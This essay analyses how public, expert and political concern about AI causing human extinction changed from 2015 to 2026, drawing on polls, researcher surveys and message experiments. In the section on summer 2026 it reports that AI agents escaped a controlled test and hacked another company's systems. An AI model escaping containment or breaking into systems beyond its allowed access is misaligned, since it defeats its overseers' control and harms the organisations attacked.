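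Americans' opinion of chatbots improved a little between January and May 2023. The share who told YouGov that AI programs that write text were good for society rose from 13% to 19%, and the share who called them bad fell from 36% to 34%.

Only the chatbot comparison began before the pause letter, so the other two miss any effect the letter had. The letter or ChatGPT may already have changed people's minds by April. If so, much of the souring would have happened in the first few months of 2023, since Monmouth found that views on everyday harm had not changed by January. But Monmouth and Pew asked different questions, so this is only a reasonable guess.

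### Falling and rising again, 2024 to 2025

If the 2023 rise in concern was a temporary reaction to the news, worry about extinction should have shrunk as people got used to chatbots. The best evidence comes from YouGov, which repeated its question about AI causing the end of the human race several times.

| When YouGov asked Americans | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023, two polls | 46% |
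| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The figure for late 2024 comes from a report by MarketingProfs, a trade site for marketers, and the two for 2025 come from YouGov (2025). A drop of ten points is well beyond sampling error in polls of this size, so some of the concern from spring 2023 faded. Nobody knows how close it came to its old level, because YouGov never asked the question before ChatGPT. If the old level was about 36%, nearly all of the 2023 increase had gone, but if it was 25%, only about half had.

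Americans' opinion of AI in general hardly changed over roughly the same period. AI Impacts records that 35% told YouGov in June 2023 that AI would have negative effects on society, compared with 34% in December 2024. People had apparently become less worried about extinction but didn't like AI any better. This roughly fits the explanation that the headlines of 2023 briefly made an extreme danger easy to think of, and newspapers then moved on to other things about AI.

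Both measures rose in 2025. The share expecting negative effects on society climbed to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. Concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June. The June figure is too close to the 46% of April 2023 for the difference to mean much.

The June poll suggests that people had become gloomier about nearly everything to do with AI. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes was about five points higher than in March, as were the shares for lost creativity, dependence on technology and less face-to-face contact. Concern about extinction rose by about the same amount, and that rise may have come from a general dislike of AI rather than new thoughts about how AI might kill people.

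YouGov may instead have reached a gloomier group of people in June by chance. An unusual sample would raise all the answers together, and a six-point difference is near the limit of what chance could produce between two polls of about 1,100 people. But the share expecting negative effects on society had also risen in March and April, which makes a fluke less likely.

American workers did not become more worried about their own jobs. In both July 2023 and June 2025, about 35% were concerned that they might lose work because of AI. The share expecting fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

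Americans were more pessimistic about other people's work than about their own. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In the same two polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

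Concern about extinction seems to have stayed near its 2025 level. YouGov found in 2026 that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't name AI, so the result can't be added to the series. Naming a specific danger tends to raise the figure, as YouGov's nuclear question showed in 2023, even though people should logically be at least as concerned about all technologies as about one of them.

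*Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, April 2026) found that 41% of people in the UK were afraid of AI and 24% thought it positive for humanity. This was the first round of a tracker, so there are no earlier results to compare it with, but later rounds may make changes in British opinion easier to follow.

### After the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and another scientist there, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 69% of Americans had followed the news that large AI companies were calling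 for a slowdown.

This was a larger shock than anything in 2023, because the machines had done something. Yet answers to repeated poll questions barely changed. In late September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so opinion may not have changed at all.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But a three-point difference between polls of about 1,300 people could easily be chance. Some people may also have reacted to the break-ins before the August poll, in which case the rise would understate the reaction.

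These questions are about AI's effects on society and daily life. In 2023, Monmouth's respondents became more worried about human survival while their answers on everyday harm did not change, and the same could have happened in 2026. To find out, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before the summer and again after it.

Several pollsters asked about human survival that September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. About a week earlier, the research firm Public First had polled 2,064 adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The majority reported in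 The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes those who saw only a moderate risk. Without them, the total is 37%.

Fear of AI can appear to rise or fall depending on which pollsters are compared. Quinnipiac's 73% is 18 points higher than Monmouth's 55% from January 2023. The two questions are similar, and a gap that large may well include a real rise. But other pairs of polls suggest a fall. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that finished on 3 June 2026, only 27% said that extinction because of AI was likely.

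The June poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6% named AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that a quarter of all voters thought AI extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, because a voter may care a lot about a danger and still put the cost of living first. Dupont had found a similar gap in Britain in 2023. Voters answered the June poll after three and a half years of news about chatbots, but before the summer's break-ins.

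## Did 2023 create the concern or make it acceptable to voice?

Most of the people who worried about AI catastrophe in 2023 would probably have felt free to say so earlier. Many would have told a pollster the same thing in 2015, and the main change was that they now thought about the danger more often. The concern becoming more acceptable to voice explains more about AI researchers, nearly half of whom had privately put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more in a survey a few months before ChatGPT. It also explains much of what politicians began to say, although some seem to have changed their minds as well.

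### Checking the predictions

The three accounts agree on some predictions and differ on others.

| What to check | If 2023 created the concern | If it made the concern acceptable to voice | If it made the concern more salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to direct questions before ChatGPT | Little worry | Considerable worry | Considerable worry |
| The same answers after the warnings | A steep rise | Little change | Little change |
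| Open questions and lists | A rise | Little change if the answers are private | A clear rise |
| Amount of public talk | A rise | A rise that lasts | A rise that fades with the news |
| Who speaks | People who have changed their minds | People who already held the view | Anyone the news reaches |

Survey answers from before ChatGPT are strong evidence against the idea that 2023 created the concern. Monmouth found that 44% of Americans were worried about AI threatening human survival in 2015 and 55% in January 2023, so even if ChatGPT caused the whole rise, the earlier figure was already four-fifths of the later one. If some people stopped worrying in between, more than a fifth of those worried in 2023 must have been new. In *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, written for AI Impacts in mid-February, the day after Monmouth published, Stein-Perlman (2023) concluded that getting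 people to care about AI was no longer the main obstacle to a better government response. This was before the pause letter and Hinton's resignation.

The warnings seem to have added little to public concern. On 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the figure was 43%. In between, Hinton had resigned, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, and the British government had held an international summit on AI safety. The fall may be due to chance, but samples this large would have revealed a substantial rise. The pause letter could still have raised concern before the first poll.

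*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT brought interest and investment into AI, which then led to more concern about where the technology was going. In this version of the creation account, which fits these dates better, ChatGPT itself raised concern and the famous signatories came afterwards. This could explain the 11-point rise that Monmouth found, but not the 44% who were worried before ChatGPT existed.

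Answers to open-ended questions changed more. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and it counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. About 7% of Americans did so in an earlier round, and its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share had more than tripled. That survey had only about 300 participants, but sampling error could not produce a gap of 17 points. The participants came from an online research panel, whose members may follow technology more closely than most people do. Britons also became more likely to pick AI from YouGov's list in 2023.

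AI came to mind more often as a possible cause of extinction, but it did not become an important political issue. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which summarizes about 28 surveys from that year, reports that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important issue.

All three accounts fit the burst of headlines in 2023, so how long the talk lasted is better evidence for choosing between them. Google searches about AI and extinction jumped that spring and then fell back. By March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) was introducing the subject as one people had collectively dropped once they began using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. The concern people express when asked fell much less. Licensing alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because an opinion that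 has become respectable stays respectable when newspapers move on. If people voice the concern when the news reminds them of it, we would expect the talk to fade as it did.

### Four theories of unspoken opinion

Political scientists have several explanations of why people might hold an opinion without expressing it, and only some of them involve hiding it.

Zaller borrowed the term "latent opinion" from V. O. Key, who discussed it in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) because he was interested in politicians who have to guess how voters will react to something that hasn't happened yet. People with a latent opinion don't mention it because they have no reason to, not because they are hiding it. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, is an example. In 2015 no one asks her about thinking machines and she has no decision to make about them, so her unease doesn't affect what she does.

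In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran argued that people often misrepresent what they want or believe because they would lose friends or a job if they were honest. He called this preference falsification. He had already used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until 1989 and then fell within months. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before that person will.

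Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory all privately fear AI. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first speaks, the other nine follow in turn. But if the second researcher needs two colleagues to go first instead of one, only the first speaks, and a visitor would conclude that the other nine aren't worried, even though all ten are as afraid as before. A signal that makes everyone slightly braver, such as Hinton's resignation, could therefore lead many more people to speak without changing anyone's beliefs.

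This describes well how licensing might work among colleagues, but it fits the public badly. Ordinary people had been reporting their worry in anonymous polls for years, so they were hiding little from pollsters. If embarrassment were keeping the figures down, people should also admit more worry online than to a telephone interviewer. Yet 55% told Monmouth by telephone in January 2023 that they were worried, while 46% told YouGov online in April that they were concerned. The comparison is crude because the questions differed, but the gap is the opposite of what we would expect if people had been too embarrassed to admit their worry.

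People might still have told pollsters what they thought but kept quiet at work. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that people constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground, and that those who think their own is losing ground keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look even rarer, which silences more people. She called this the spiral of silence. To measure it, she asked Germans to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who held a particular view, and to say whether they would want to discuss it.

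No pollster seems to have tried the train question on AI catastrophe before 2023. Stein-Perlman gives one informal equivalent when he says the polls matched what he knew from talking to Uber drivers, who were worried about AI and evidently willing to tell a passenger. On other subjects, Carroll Glynn and colleagues combined the existing studies in 1997 and found only a very small relationship between thinking that others agreed and being willing to speak. Noelle-Neumann also had in mind morally charged disputes in which people know the two sides. In 2015 few Americans would have known what their neighbours thought about superintelligent machines, or been shunned for having a view on them.

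Commentators often mention the Overton window alongside these theories, but it describes a change without explaining it. The usual evidence that the window has moved is that politicians have started saying new things, and a senator who starts warning about extinction may have feared it for years or only recently read about it.

Key's theory therefore fits the public best, because it doesn't assume that people felt ashamed or changed their minds. Kuran's should fit better where speaking up could hurt someone's career, as it might for a scientist who needs grants or a politician who needs to look serious.

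### What AI researchers believed before they spoke

Surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues show what AI researchers thought before ChatGPT. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes their 2016 survey, which they sent to the 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference the year before. About 21% replied. Grace's team asked the researchers to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%.

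Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and 738 people replied, about 17% of those they contacted. The median respondent again gave the worst outcome a 5% chance, but 48% gave it at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it none. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69%. This rise can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT, which came out a few months later.

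The low response rates are a problem because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future. But even if everyone who ignored the 2022 survey thought the danger was zero, a couple of hundred published researchers still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. By comparison, the extinction statement had roughly 350 signatories when it appeared, many of them executives or scholars from other fields.

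A researcher's answer of 5% is harder to interpret. Someone dividing 100% among five boxes may put a small number in the last one just to avoid leaving it empty. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In 2022 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median was 5%. They asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control the AI, and the median was 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Members of the public made much the same mistake when a YouGov question named nuclear weapons.

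When the team surveyed a larger group in the autumn of 2023, after all the warnings, the median estimate for the worst outcome was still 5%. The typical researcher's private estimate had not changed in seven years, but the number willing to sign a sentence containing the word "extinction" had grown from very few to hundreds. This is what we would expect if 2023 made the concern acceptable to voice. Researchers could evidently express concern in 2015 as long as they put it mildly. Thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that January, which asked only for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do".

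Colleagues also gave worried researchers reasons not to state their concern strongly. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with AI experts from 2022, before ChatGPT, many of whom disliked the stories the public hears about AI. One said that books about superintelligence made the subject "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. According to the paper, such experts thought talk of extinction distracted people from more urgent problems, so they were not hiding a fear of their own. But their disapproval would have given a worried colleague reason to keep quiet.

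Some prominent people voiced the concern without waiting for it to become acceptable. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Sam Altman wrote something very similar on his blog in 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI. Both were rich enough not to need the approval of grant committees.

The idea that 2023 made an existing concern acceptable to voice fits Hinton and Bengio less well, though their names gave that year's warnings the most weight. A 2015 article in The New Yorker described Hinton telling the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he did not expect machines to match people before 2070 and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless" about how AI would be used. Asked why he did the research, he said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. His pessimism was therefore public eight years before he left Google, but it was chiefly about governments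 using AI to terrorise people. His later belief that smarter machines might be only years away was new. Bengio has said that he came across the arguments about catastrophe well before 2023 but paid little attention to them until ChatGPT, so he had not been holding back a concern he already had.

Other researchers may not have considered the danger at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about safety research may have made people worry, or worried people may have read more of it, but in both cases many in the profession had no concern to hide. Some eminent researchers also remained openly scornful. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the warnings of 2023 "preposterously ridiculous", according to Heaven.

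For researchers as a group, the best explanation is still that the concern became more acceptable to voice, since their typical private estimate of the risk stayed the same while public statements multiplied. But the two most famous signatories changed their minds before they spoke out.

### Politicians and journalists

In 2016 a White House report on the future of AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, joked about the subject at the United Nations in 2019, wondering whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Two years later his government wrote in its AI strategy that it took the long-term risk from advanced AI seriously, but few people outside the field noticed the sentence.

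On 30 March 2023, in the week of the pause letter, a reporter told the White House press secretary that, according to one expert, everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped, and the room laughed. *Big bang, low bar* describes how, within months, both the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing the possibility. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models, but the governor rejected it.

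Not every politician accepted the warning. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a House of Lords report that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. This was still a change from laughing at such fears, because the committee treated them as worth discussing and gave reasons for rejecting them.

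Von der Leyen could quote a list of eminent scientists, which protected her from the ridicule a politician might have met for saying the same thing in 2019. If she and others already believed the danger was real, the scientists' support mainly made it acceptable to say so, but speeches can't show whether they did.

A survey of local officials in the United States comes closer to measuring private views, and it suggests that more changed than what politicians felt free to say. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares answers from 2022 and 2023. The share with negative views of AI rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating it rose from 56% to 74%. Officials answering a researcher's questionnaire had little reason to fear ridicule in either year, so their opinions probably changed. The survey covered only local officials and asked about AI in general,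 so some may have been worried about election misinformation, for example, and not about extinction. Still, the 20-point rise in negative views in a year is larger than any shift the general public showed on human survival, which better fits the idea that 2023 created concern than the idea that it made existing concern acceptable to voice.

Journalists had a simpler reason to write about extinction in 2023: important people were talking about it. The political scientist Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that American reporters tend to limit the opinions in their stories to the range they hear from officials and other established figures. A reporter who wanted to write about human extinction in 2019 had a philosopher and a few polls to quote. In June 2023 she could quote two Turing Award winners and the chief executives of the companies making the technology. Jenna Burrell of the research institute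 Data and Society told Heaven that the chorus had become "too loud to be ignored". The reporter didn't have to believe the warning, or to have believed it all along, because she could attribute it to somebody else. The coverage therefore shows that sources had become willing to speak, but it shows very little about what journalists thought.

### What a warning does to the people who read it

Experiments can show whether an expert warning is able to create concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the three largest, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI destroying humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about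 AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

People who read about extinction then rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale. The difference there was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

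If Monmouth's four answers are scored from 1 to 4, the average rose by about 0.31 between 2015 and January 2023, or about a tenth of the scale's range. Reading five headlines moved Hoes and Gilardi's participants by 6% or 7% of the range of their scale. The questions are too different for the numbers to be equivalent, but the experiments suggest that reading a few headlines can produce a change similar in size to the one Monmouth recorded over eight years. Warnings therefore plausibly created some of the concern that polls recorded later in 2023.

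Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect straight after people had read the headlines, so it may also have been brief. If it fades within days, an experiment could detect it even though YouGov's figures stayed flat from April to November. By 2024 most participants, including most of the control group, had presumably heard that experts were worried about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of one more reminder. Hearing the idea for the first time might have a larger effect.

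Readers in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them within ten years. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for many critics' fear that talk of extinction would distract people from those harms. Some results pointed slightly towards distraction and others slightly away from it.

A longer and more personal warning seems to have a larger effect, at least on a willing audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would end in extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. The change in views was especially clear among newcomers to the subject. The share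 who thought the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%. The audience had chosen to attend, though, and started out far more worried than the public. The study had no comparison group, and one of its co-authors was the book author who spoke at the event, so attendees may have given answers they thought would please him.

People who work to spread such warnings have been less impressed by the results. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Extinction did worst of the themes they tried, and messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. If that is right, a warning may convince someone that AI is dangerous without giving them anything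 further to say or do about it.

The public also had its own reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the experts. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. Just under a quarter of those who disagreed didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and about 9% thought people would keep AI under control. Many of them had evidently understood the warning but ranked it low, even though the most famous people in the field supported it.

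### The resignation of September 2026

The same dispute returned when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had taken second place to products got 6.1 million views, about one twenty-fifth as many. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about a million.

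The message was so similar each time that something else must explain the difference. Lichtenberg thinks it was mainly anger about data centres, which most Americans had come to oppose during the spring. There was no such anger when Hinton resigned in 2023. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* mentions the summer's break-ins, which involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sharma's post came before the break-ins and just as opinion on data centres was turning, so comparing it with Coxon's can't show whether the break-ins or the anger mattered more.

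Coxon was also unusually believable. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any shares in the company, and so had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful its products were. People had often accused the executives who signed the 2023 statement of exaggerating for gain. Luck probably played a part too, since chance can decide which of several similar posts sets off an availability cascade.

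The clearest sign that the concern had become acceptable to voice is how Coxon's former colleagues responded to his resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, and two other safety researchers at the company supported his account. In 2023 Hinton felt he had to leave his employer to talk freely. Three years later, staff at a leading AI company were discussing human extinction under their own names while still working there. Coxon did not make this possible, since more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support tools for slowing development, and Anthropic's own chief executive had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

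After 2023, politicians went further in voicing alarm about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Washington forum where the main speakers were Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. A politician of either party could now express alarm about AI and point to an ally who had done the same.

Public concern about AI ending humanity rose after 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Other polls that month found smaller political differences. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that views of AI did not closely follow party. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 17%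 on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, though 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk.

If YouGov's figures are right, the worry becoming more acceptable to voice probably doesn't explain the change in public opinion, because conservatives were just as concerned as liberals in 2023 and had Bannon and Cruz to make the worry respectable. But their president opposed restrictions on AI, while liberals heard the warning from politicians they trusted and could connect it with technology companies they had come to dislike. Some liberals probably became more afraid, and others may have used the question to express their opinion of the companies.
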